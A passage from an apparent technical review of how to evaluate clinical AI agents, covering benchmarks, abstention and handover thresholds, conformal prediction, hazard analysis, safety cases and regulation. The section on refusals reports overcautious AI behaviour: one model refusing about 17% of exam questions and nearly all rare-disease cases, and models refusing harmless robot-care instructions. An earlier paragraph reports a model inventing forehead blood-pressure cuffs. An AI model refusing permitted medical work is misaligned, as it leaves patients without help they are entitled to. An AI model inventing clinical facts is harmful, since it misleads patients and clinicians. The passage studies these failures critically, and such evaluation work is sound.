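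Five doctors averaged 66% on the questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Most of the others scored below 50%. On a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 chose to measure the pressure again and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for the forehead.

The models and the doctors struggled with different questions. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, the doctors averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%, almost the same as on the whole test. With only 20 questions, the model's true score could be between 32% and 70%, but the result is still a reason not to choose test cases only by what clinicians find difficult.

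Kim and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how well its answers agreed when they asked it each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days each time. The best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were more so. They also report much worse Brier scores on these questions than on 254 ordinary clinical knowledge questions.

The overconfidence may be partly a product of the method. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which leaves little random variation. If they did so in these runs, little besides a trivial change of age could make the answers differ, so high agreement was likely whether or not the answers were right. Brier scores also tend to be worse on harder questions. The plots of agreement against accuracy are better evidence of overconfidence, but anyone repeating the test should use a temperature above zero.

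The test also lacks unaltered versions of its questions, so the scores reflect both the effect of the twist and the difficulty of the subject. The researchers concede that their questions are unlikely to arise in practice, and that reviewers checked the medical content but did not check whether each question triggers inflexible thinking.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) paired 100 questions from MedQA, a public collection of licensing-exam questions, with altered copies in which "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. In those questions the new option is literally true, unlike the "insufficient information" option that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used.

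| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, option replaced (of 68) | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

(These are the counts in the paper's table. The text assigns the losses of the third, fourth and fifth models to the wrong ones, and the printed confidence intervals fit a test of 74 questions better than one of 68.)

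All six models scored between 81% and 96% on the original questions, and between 43% and 84% after the option was replaced. The first two models in the table, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost the least, and DeepSeek-R1's loss of six is close to what chance could produce. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by only five questions before the change, and both then lost more than a third of their correct answers, which a buyer could not have predicted from an ordinary exam score.

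Bedi and colleagues attribute the losses to reliance on patterns. This is probably part of the explanation, but models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is seldom the right choice in exams. No doctors took the altered test, so the models' losses can't be compared with human ones. A simple control would be to replace the right option with "none of the other answers" in questions so easy that the model never misses them. If the model then gets them wrong, the phrase is causing the errors.

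None of the models in these two studies is newer than early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method is easy to reuse. A hospital can take 70 questions from its own field, have a clinician check the altered versions, and spend an afternoon running the original and altered questions on the model it plans to buy. New questions are better than published ones, which may now be in the training data.

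### Changes of wording that should not matter

Patients' messages differ from exam questions in style as well as content, and may contain slang, a dramatic tone or typing errors. Typing errors are common on the web, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes them, but it may not include messy messages that call for a clinical decision. Patients in distress are more likely to write in a hurry, so if that style led an agent to give less cautious advice, the people harmed would be those who urgently need care.

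An assessor can test for this by taking a few hundred real messages and changing their style while keeping the medical facts the same. The assessor can add typing errors, make the tone hesitant or dramatic, or remove words that reveal the patient's gender. Each altered version should contain one change, and a clinician should confirm that the right advice is still the same. A misspelt drug name may fail this check, because it could turn one medicine into another. The assessor also needs to run each original message twice, to see how often the advice changes when the wording is identical.

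Suppose a system receives the same 200 patient messages twice and gives different advice the second time for 8 of them, 4 in each direction. Adding typing errors to the messages changes the advice from "see a clinician" to "manage at home" for 24 patients and the other way for 8. That is 32 patients, or 16%, compared with 4% from repetition alone, and a split as uneven as 24 to 8 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Reporting only the net change of 16 patients would leave out half of the changes. Overall accuracy might reveal even less, because new errors in one direction can cancel corrections in the other.

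The same pairs work for dialect and for other languages. A native speaker should write the second version, since machine translation tends to produce the standard wording that the model already handles well. Results should be reported separately for each group of patients. If the agent misreads "cobwebs in my eye" for one patient in fifty, and nearly all of those patients come from the same region, the low average error rate across the clinic will hide that patients from that region bear most of the risk.

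## Deciding when the system should answer, ask or hand over

A clinical agent can answer a message, ask the patient a question or hand the conversation to a person. Scores for confidence and unfamiliarity protect patients only if a rule uses them to choose among these actions. The rule has to limit the errors that reach patients without withholding so many answers that it delays care and overloads the staff.

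### Coverage and error rate

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself. The error rate, which researchers often call "risk", is the share of those answers that are wrong. A report needs both figures because a system can often lower its error rate just by answering fewer inputs.

Suppose an eye clinic tests its agent on 1,000 messages at four confidence thresholds:

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered | Handed over |
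|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 150 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 72 | 9% | 200 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 20 | 4% | 500 |
| 0.98 | 20% | 4 | 2% | 800 |

Plotting the error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. At full coverage, the curve shows the model's error rate with no safeguard. If the confidence score ranks answers well, the curve drops steeply as coverage falls, because the messages the system stops answering first contain a large share of the errors. Here the 200 least confident messages contain 78 of the 150 errors. With an uninformative score, the curve would stay flat at 15%.

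*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. A model trained to abstain may have no threshold to adjust, so it provides only one point instead of a curve. The paper compares such models with others at the same coverage. For example, if a rival model answers 80% of the messages and gets 7% of those wrong, it should be compared with the clinic's agent at 80% coverage, where the agent's error rate is 9%, not at 50% coverage, where it is 4%.

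A falling error rate can also hide dangerous misses. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports on a classifier for images of the digestive tract. In one test, its accuracy rose from 68.3% when it labelled every image to 85.2% when it labelled only 25% of them, mainly because it made fewer mistakes on normal images. It still detected only 61.1% of the abnormal images in that 25%. A symptom checker could improve its error rate in the same way, by answering mostly routine messages, so an assessor should plot a separate curve for missed emergencies.

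### The cost rule

To choose a point on the curve, the clinic has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with a handover. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *W* the cost of a wrong answer and *H* the cost of a handover. Answering costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, so the agent should answer only if

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *H*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *H*/*W*

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. Penalizing wrong answers during training follows the same reasoning. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so clinicians can use any unit that makes the costs easy to compare.

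If a wrong answer carries a loss of 20 units and a handover a loss of 2, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. A reply with a stated confidence of 0.95 meets this threshold, and its expected loss appears to be 0.05 × 20 = 1. But if such replies are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is actually 0.20 × 20 = 4, twice that of handing over. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* makes the general point that a rule based on confidence inherits the model's miscalibration. If the system instead used the accuracy measured at each confidence level, it would treat a stated 0.95 as 0.80 and hand over.

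With these costs, the clinic's 1,000 messages cost 3,000 units with no threshold, 1,840 at 0.70, 1,400 at 0.90 and 1,680 at 0.98. Handing over every message would cost 2,000. The agent should hand over the 300 messages with confidence between 0.70 and 0.90, because it gets 52 of them wrong, or 17%, and answering costs more than handing over when the error rate is above 10%. The error rate for all messages answered at the 0.70 threshold is only 9% because that average includes many easy messages.

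A single confidence threshold rarely suits every topic. Giving a wrong clinic address might be less harmful than a handover, in which case the agent should always answer. If the harm of missing a retinal detachment is set at 400 units, the required confidence is 0.995, and few agents could demonstrate that accuracy in a test of realistic size. Reports of flashes of light should therefore go to a person whatever the agent's confidence score.

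The person who takes over can also make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time, at the same 20 units per error, the expected loss from a handover is 3 units and the confidence required to answer falls to 0.85. Their error rate may be higher if they tend to trust the agent's draft.

The agent should ask a question if the loss from asking, plus the expected loss from what follows, is lower than the expected loss from answering or handing over now. At a confidence of 0.80, the expected loss is 4 for answering and 2 for handing over. Suppose the patient's time spent on a question counts as a loss of 0.3. In 70% of cases the reply raises the confidence to 0.96, which reduces the expected loss from answering to 0.8. In the other 30% it lowers the confidence to about 0.43, and the agent hands over. The expected loss from asking is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.46, which is less than 2, so the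 agent should ask.

### The York safety monitor

Aftab applies a rule of this kind to a pipeline agent. A "safety monitor" sits between the component that classifies the request and the dialogue manager, which chooses the next action. If the entropy score from the dropout experiment exceeds a set threshold, the monitor blocks the classifier's guess before the dialogue manager can act on it. The agent then asks the patient to rephrase or, in critical and highly uncertain cases, hands over to a clinician.

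Aftab's analyses of two other prototypes add a third response, confirmation. The symptom checker would repeat its interpretation of an ambiguous message before opening a questionnaire. An agent for diabetes in pregnancy would confirm the patient's weight and trimester before calculating a daily insulin dose.

The insulin agent shows why a monitor needs confirmation as well as an uncertainty score. It multiplies the patient's weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. A woman who weighs 70 kg would get 63 units in the last trimester. If she types "154", her weight in pounds, the result is 138.6 units. A number is a familiar reply to a question about weight, so its entropy may well be low. Asking "154 kilograms, is that right?" gives her a chance to catch the mistake.

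Aftab expects the extra words in a patient's rephrasing to lower the entropy, but does not discuss the risk that a patient whose symptom is not on the list will keep rewording it until it resembles one that is. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets past is 66%. Allowing one rephrasing and then handing over is safer.

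The thesis measures the entropy score on messages about the listed symptoms and on off-topic messages, but not on messages about other medical complaints. It does not test the monitor with patients.

### Replies with many claims

A monitor for a pipeline agent judges one label per message, but a language model may write ten claims in one reply, and the patient could act on any of them. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims, so a reply can be unsafe even if every claim passes a threshold of 0.90.

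The cost rule can still be used if the assessor adds up the expected cost of each claim:

(1 − p₁) × W₁ + (1 − p₂) × W₂ + … < *H*

If an answer contains ten claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct and a loss of 20 units if wrong, its total expected loss is 10 units, five times the loss from a handover. In practice, most claims matter less than a dose or a decision about urgency, so each needs its own loss value. Expected losses can be added even when errors are not independent, but the total depends on a reasonable estimate of each claim's probability of being correct. Such estimates are hard to obtain, since even the best score that Han and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.83.

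The software also has to hold back the whole reply until the check is complete, because patients can act on text as it appears word by word. It can then remove a doubtful claim, ask a question or hand over. Removing a claim may also remove a warning, so the software needs to check the shortened reply against the list of required content. When the agent declines to answer, it should still give any urgent advice that applies. For example, it can tell a patient, "I can't tell what is causing the flashes, but you need an eye examination today."

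Health dialogue systems should also separate uncertainty in the medical evidence from uncertainty in the model's output. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends reporting the strength of the evidence and the model's confidence in its own summary as two figures, and not handing the conversation over only because the evidence is weak. For example, an agent that correctly says the evidence for a supplement is weak doesn't need to hand over.

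### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose an eye clinic has 99 labelled messages not used for training. For each message, it calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the right intent, then sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set for a new message contains every intent with a probability of at least 0.15.

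If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that its score is no higher than the 90th score, in which case the right intent is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated, but a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

The size of the set can determine what the agent does. If the intents have probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%, the set contains one intent and the agent proceeds. If the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, the set contains two, and the agent asks a question to distinguish them. If the set contains all three, the agent hands over.

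The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It does not mean that sets with a single intent are right 90% of the time. It is also an average over all messages, and *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each class requires calibration within each class. If 5% of messages report flashes, the sets could contain the right intent for 94% of the other messages but only 14% of those about flashes, and still reach 90% overall. (Papers on conformal prediction call this percentage "coverage", which is different from the share of messages the agent answers.)

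The argument about the ranking assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new message and the calibration messages could be shuffled without changing their statistics. Unfamiliar inputs break this assumption. When a caller reports that a grandson has drunk the eye drops, none of the clinic's three intents is right, so no set can contain the right one. The classifier in the earlier example assigns 93.6% to "report a symptom", so the set contains only that intent and the agent proceeds as if the answer were certain.

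*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, this kept the share of sets containing the correct answer closer to the target than the standard method did when the subject changed. But it can't help much if nothing in the calibration data resembles the new message.

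The guarantee can also fail when the patients stay the same but the software changes. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models in 12 configurations, varying settings such as the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights. They found that when a model is calibrated and tested in the same configuration, the results can substantially overstate how often the sets will contain the right answer after the configuration changes. A clinic should therefore recalibrate after every change of model or settings, including changes made by the supplier.

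Conformal prediction also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits intents and exam options but not free text. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical exam questions, using 30% of each dataset for calibration and 70% for testing. Larger prediction sets generally went with lower accuracy, so their size was a useful warning sign. The researchers list free-form medical tasks as future work.

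### Whether models abstain when they should

Machcha and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini remove key facts from the questions and gave the models an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right in 77.55% of the altered cases they labelled. The model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where abstaining was right, and 71.43% of its abstentions were justified.

The figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. Abstaining was right in 77.55% of cases, so a model that abstained at random would have been right to do so about 78% of the time, slightly more often than this one. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 49 cases, in which the model abstained seven times, five of them correctly. The finding that the model seldom abstains is more reliable.

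Giving the models an option to abstain affected their uncertainty more than removing the facts did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found something similar in older models, including GPT-4o and o1. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing information, these models recognised almost none of the questions they should have abstained from answering.

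Models may also continue to answer when the evidence is false or missing. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models altered medical evidence and found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%. An AI judge looked only for outright refusals, so a cautious answer would not have counted. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. Even so, these studies suggest that developers should not rely on the model alone to decide when to abstain.

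### Asking follow-up questions

When the patient has left something out, asking a question is often better than refusing to answer. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses its questions by expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of the possible diagnoses. With four equally likely diagnoses, the entropy is 2 bits. A question that splits them two and two gains 1 bit, while one that confirms or rules out a single diagnosis gains 0.81 bits, so the agent prefers the first. The agent also treats closely related diseases as partly the same, so that it does not waste questions on minor variants.

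The researchers tested it on 469 cases with a simulated patient, using Llama 3.3-70B. When they hid most of the clinical information, accuracy was 26.9 percentage points higher than without questions. Most of that gain came from asking questions at all, since accuracy was only 5.7 points higher than for an agent that asked questions without this calculation.

After about nine questions per case, MedClarify's first diagnosis was right in only 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the dataset. If the system must be 90% likely to be right before it answers, it should usually hand over. The simulated patient answered from the clinical record, which included laboratory results that a patient at home may not have. Hiding those results reduced accuracy more than hiding any other kind of information.

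Expected information gain ignores how dangerous each diagnosis is. If the single diagnosis in the example is a heart attack, the question that gains only 0.81 bits should come first. In one of the published cases, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. MedClarify correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis after ten questions, but an agent talking to such a patient at home should send him to emergency care before asking any of them.

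An agent also has to recognise when it has asked enough. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models almost always noticed when a logic problem lacked information. But when two facts were missing, the models underestimated how many were missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right facts to ask for in more than 40% of these problems.

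The same study used diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines and textbooks, in which one finding determines what to ask next. For example, the next examination depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic. Asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got every fact it needed. For a few dangerous complaints, developers can avoid both problems by writing the required questions and their order in ordinary code.

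Assessors should score whether the answer is right and also, as Huang and colleagues do, whether the system collected enough facts to determine it. Huang's team reports that one mid-sized model got roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ cases right using only the incomplete information. Scoring only accuracy would credit that model's questions for answers it could have reached without asking them.

### Refusals that prevent few errors

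Refusing more often does not necessarily make a system safer. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 licensing-exam questions (17.4%) and 1,115 of 1,122 cases on a test of rare diseases. Three other models, including GPT-5, refused almost nothing on either test.

These refusals had little to do with how difficult the questions were. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Refusals clustered in basic science and, on the rare-disease test, in inherited metabolic disorders. Many were empty responses, which suggests that they came from a content filter rather than from the model's uncertainty.

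Okonkwo and colleagues emphasise that Fable 5 was the most accurate model on the exam once they excluded refusals, at 96.6%. But Fable 5 answered only 83% of the questions, while GPT-5 answered all of them with 96.0% accuracy. These figures imply about 36 wrong answers from Fable 5 and 51 from GPT-5. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of 20 units and each handover a penalty of 2, Fable 5's 15 fewer errors reduce its total by 300 units, but its 222 refusals, counted as handovers, add 444. The models differ in other ways too, so this calculation only illustrates the scale of the trade-off.

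Refusal rates on exams may not carry over to conversations. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 mental-health conversations, Fable 5 refused three, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and the other 18 models refused none. Several of Opus 5's refusals concerned psychiatric medication, which patients may urgently need help with.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that gave commands to a care robot. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and models that refused more of these were no less likely to carry out harmful ones. An assessor therefore has to measure needless refusals and unsafe answers separately.

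*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and mental-health professionals interpret refusals, warns that a refusal can add to a person's distress or hinder their care. When a system refuses, it should at least tell the patient where to go next and how soon.

### Thresholds in daily use

A threshold can work well in testing and fail with real patients if the test cases were too easy. Suppose a developer tests with clear messages about one symptom each, and answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more are right 97% of the time, with an average loss of 0.6 units per answer. Real patients mention two complaints at once or forget when they had their operation, so accuracy at the same confidence falls to 85% and the average loss rises to 3 units, more than the loss from a handover. The number of handovers may hardly change, so staff who see only the messages handed over would not notice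 the problem. Clinicians therefore also need to check a random sample of the messages that the agent answered itself.

The threshold also determines how much work the staff receive. If the eye clinic gets 1,000 messages a day and hands over half of them, the staff need 50 hours a day to handle them at six minutes each. With only 28 hours, they can handle 280. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of student withdrawals, distinguishes a rule that avoids uncertain decisions from one that fixes the workload and takes the highest-risk cases first. A clinic with too few staff could rank messages by (1 − *p*) × *W*, so that a possible detachment comes before a parking question the agent is unsure about. The remaining 220 patients would still need something safer than the answer the agent rejected, such as a telephone number and a list of urgent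 symptoms.

Long queues also lower the confidence that the cost rule requires before the system answers. If waiting doubles the cost of a handover from 2 to 4 units, the required confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80. An understaffed clinic could therefore let less certain answers through while appearing to follow its own rule. It should set a maximum error rate that does not change with the length of the queue.

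Handing cases over can create a lot of work for people. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, the system reached 100% accuracy only when it passed 53.58% of cases to a human counsellor, assuming the counsellors made no mistakes. If they judged 90% of those cases correctly, overall accuracy would be about 95%.

Handovers may also affect some patients more than others. Suppose the agent hands over 20% of messages from 900 patients who use standard wording and 60% from 100 who write in dialect. The overall rate is 24%, which looks moderate, but dialect speakers are three times as likely to wait for a person. Lowering the confidence the agent needs to answer them would shorten the wait but could expose them to more wrong answers, whereas training the agent on their wording addresses the cause.

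Language can have a similar effect on refusals. *HealMed* (2026) tested GPT-4o with 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused only 0.44% overall, or about 16 questions, but 14 of those were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two, so the gap was largely gone in the newer model. An agent that refuses nobody can still give worse answers in some languages, so the clinic should report coverage, error rate and waiting time for each group of patients.

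## Judging the risk to patients before and after release

Tests of a clinical agent produce fault rates, such as the share of replies that contain an invented claim. The risk to patients also depends on how often the situation arises, how severe the outcome is and whether anyone catches the error in time. For example, an agent that occasionally misses a detaching retina can do more harm than one that often gives the wrong opening hours, because the patient may lose their sight.

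### From a fault rate to a risk

For one kind of error, the expected number of bad outcomes is

*N* × *s* × *f* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of conversations, *s* is the share in which the situation arises, and *f* is the fault rate in that situation. The variable *c* is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *h* is the chance that an uncaught error leads to the bad outcome. A severity weight puts different outcomes on one scale.

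The table works through two errors by an eye clinic's agent that makes 10,000 calls a month. All the figures are invented.

| | Patient reports new flashes, agent records none | Patient asks for opening hours, agent gives the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in which this comes up | 100 | 3,000 |
| Fault rate | 5% | 2% |
| Errors | 5 | 60 |
| Share caught in time | 60% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors | 2 | 30 |
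| Chance of the bad outcome | 10% (lost vision) | 100% (wasted journey) |
| Bad outcomes | 0.2 | 30 |
| Severity of each | 400 units | 1 unit |
| Risk per month | 80 units | 30 units |

The agent gets opening hours wrong 12 times as often as it misses flashes, but the missed flashes carry nearly three times the risk. At 0.2 cases a month, the clinic should expect two or three patients a year to lose vision.

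That forecast is sensitive to errors in the four rates (*s*, *f*, 1 − *c* and *h*). If each true rate could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the result could range from one injury in nearly seven years to 38 a year. The calculation is more useful for comparing hazards and finding the rate that most needs measuring.

Often that is the catch rate, which has to be estimated from errors of the same kind. If staff review only calls with a low confidence score, and the agent gives a high score to the calls where it misses the flashes, nobody catches these errors, however good the reviewers are at spotting others. The expected number of injuries then rises from 2.4 a year to 6.

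### Guide words on the Hinata data flows

An assessor can't calculate the risk of a hazard that nobody has thought of, so hazard analysis is used to search for hazards systematically. For Hinata, the automated caller that several NHS trusts use after cataract surgery, Aftab used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). The analyst draws a diagram of the information that passes between the parts of the system, including the people, then applies five guide words to each flow: omission, commission (something happens that should not), early, late and value (the content is wrong). For each combination that makes sense, the analyst records the cause, the effect and a safeguard.

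| Flow | Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of next action | Omission | The slot for a symptom is empty | Wrong intent, or an error in the form | Ask the patient to confirm critical symptoms |
| Intent classification | Value | The intent is wrong | Sparse or wrong training data | More data, a confidence threshold and a fallback |
| Conversation input | Late | The referral decision comes late | Network delay or interface bug | Faster software and network |
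| Supervisor's input | Early | The supervisor decides too soon | Human error | Lock the fields until the summary is ready |
| Supervisor's input | Omission | The supervisor enters nothing | Human error | A timeout warning on the dashboard |

Aftab condensed dozens of such rows into four failure modes: a wrong intent, a wrong or missing symptom value, a wrong or premature entry by the supervisor, and a referral that the supervisor delays. These can lead to four hazards: under-referral, over-referral, late referral and mistaking one patient for another.

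The analysis marks "commission" as not applicable to the flow that carries Hinata's replies, which is reasonable for an agent that fills in templates. In an agent built around a large language model, commission would be one of the most productive guide words, because it covers fabricated advice. The other four also apply. "Omission" covers a missing warning, and "value" a wrong dose. "Early" would cover an agent that recommends a dose before it knows the child's weight, and "late" one that asks ten questions before it sends a patient with severe chest pain to hospital. Aftab proposes extending SHARD to language models with retrieval but leaves the work to others.

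### Scoring the hazards

The next step gives each hazard a severity and a likelihood. The thesis uses a five-by-five matrix from the NHS:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
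| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A risk rated 5 is unacceptable, and the organisation must eliminate or control a risk rated 4. A risk rated 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. Risks rated 1 or 2 are acceptable, although the organisation should still reduce a risk rated 2 further where the benefit justifies the cost.

In workshops, the Hinata developers and clinicians judged that under-referral could lead to a missed retinal detachment and permanent loss of vision, which counts as "major" harm. They rated its likelihood "low", so it scores 3 on the matrix. Late referral and mistaken identity also score 3. Over-referral, which worries patients and uses up appointments but rarely injures anyone, scores 1.

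The thesis then makes an arithmetic error that others could easily copy. It multiplies 4 for "major" by 2 for "low" to get 8, and scores over-referral as 2 × 2 = 4, although "minor" is the lowest of the five severities. Neither calculation matches the printed matrix, which has no rating above 5. The resulting risk categories are the same as the matrix's, so the conclusion doesn't change. Multiplying the labels also assumes that a "major" harm is exactly twice as bad as a "significant" one, which nobody has established.

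The likelihood ratings are a bigger concern. All four hazards are rated "low", with no count of failures to support the rating and no figure for how rare "low" is. The group relied on several safeguards that it considered independent, including what the thesis calls a mandatory human review. But reviewers check a call only if the agent was uncertain or the call is part of a routine sample. They don't see a confident mistake in an unsampled call, so the main protection against it is the summary that Hinata reads back to the patient.

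The matrix is also coarse. A "major" hazard scores 3 whether its likelihood is low or medium, so the score would be the same if the group mistook a medium likelihood for a low one.

### From hazards to a safety argument

Aftab used the hazards to derive requirements for the system, the model and the data. The table lists the most important. Recall is the share of genuine reports of a symptom that the model recognises.

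| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| System | Let the patient confirm or correct what the agent recorded; fall back when confidence is below a validated threshold; show the supervisor both the transcript and the agent's interpretation |
| Model | At least 90% accuracy overall; at least 90% recall for critical intents; detection of out-of-distribution messages with at least 90% accuracy |
| Data | At least 20 different training sentences for each symptom and for out-of-distribution messages; real patients' wording; no intent below 10% of the dataset |

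A recall of 90% allows the classifier to miss one report in ten before the other safeguards act. This requirement also needs to apply to each symptom separately, because if the classifier recognised every report of four symptoms but only half the reports of flashing lights, its average recall over the five would still be 90%.

Twenty sentences are too few to demonstrate even that level. If the classifier gets all 20 right in a test, its true recall could still be as low as 86%. The test would need 29 sentences, all classified correctly, to rule out a recall below 90%. Twenty is a minimum, and the developers added more examples as Hinata matured.

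A safety case links hazards, requirements and evidence in one argument. Aftab writes it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The top claim is that Hinata is acceptably safe for follow-up after surgery within a defined clinical pathway. It splits into four claims, one for each hazard. The claim about under-referral splits into claims about recognition, understanding, decision-making and response generation. The claim about understanding splits again into claims about the model and its data, supported by evidence such as a recall score and the results of an out-of-distribution test. Separate arguments support the underlying assumptions, such as the completeness of the list of five symptoms, which is based on the literature and clinicians' advice.

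Laying the argument out like this lets a reader find gaps. The hazard log lists supervisor error as a cause of under-referral, but the argument for that hazard has branches only for the four software components. A second gap is that the requirement specifies 90% *accuracy* in detecting out-of-distribution messages, while the matching claim in the argument specifies 90% *confidence*. An overconfident model could therefore satisfy the claim and fail the requirement.

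The notation can also mark a claim as undeveloped. In the safety case for the insulin prototype, Aftab marks the claim that the model manages its own uncertainty this way, because nobody had built that safeguard. Readers of the diagram can see that the case is incomplete.

### What three interviews can show

Aftab evaluated the Hinata safety case by showing it to three people, the technical lead and two clinicians who knew the follow-up pathway, in two online sessions of about 40 and 30 minutes. They agreed that the hazards were realistic. The medical director valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" for the hospital board, and the technical lead said it forced people to think in a structured way.

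The interviews are good evidence that engineers and clinicians can both understand the result. They provide little evidence that the list of hazards is complete, since people who read a plausible list seldom notice what is missing. The technical lead had helped design the system, and Aftab analysed the transcripts alone. The interviews also could not show that the safeguards work. A stronger test of completeness would be to have a second team analyse the same diagrams without seeing the first list, or to compare the hazard log with the incidents that staff report after release.

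### What the NHS and device regulators ask

In England, two NHS standards make this kind of work compulsory for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the product into use. Both require a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician with training in risk management), a hazard log and a written safety case, which the organisation must keep up to date. A hospital can't rely on the supplier's safety case alone, because the supplier doesn't know who will read the alerts there at weekends. Aftab scored Hinata's hazards in line with DCB0160. Neither standard sets a maximum rate of fabrication or a minimum level of calibration, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to choose and defend their own limits.

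Medical-device law applies on top of these standards if the product counts as a device.

| Region | When a health agent is a device | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment | Registration, evidence of safety and performance, and monitoring after release; since June 2025, makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths sooner |
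| European Union | The same principle applies; software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or above | Clinical evaluation, assessment by an independent body and monitoring after release; the AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data, logging and human oversight |
| United States | The law exempts some software for professionals who can check the basis of its advice, but the exemption does not extend to software that advises patients | Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale for higher-risk products; the FDA can authorise a plan for later model changes in advance |

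All three systems start from the maker's intended purpose. An agent sold to triage patients is therefore likely to count as a medical device, while a general chatbot may not, even if far more people ask it about their symptoms. As a result, the most widely used chatbots face the lightest medical rules. An assessor should compare the stated purpose with logs of what people ask, because a gap between the two is itself a hazard.

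A developer should recheck a product's class before each major release because the rules change. In December 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed a revision of its device regulation.

### Models alone and people using them

A safety case for a chatbot usually rests on tests of the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026) that such tests provide little information about the people who use the chatbot.

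Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

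| Model | Alone: right course of action | Alone: names a relevant condition | With a user: names one during the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

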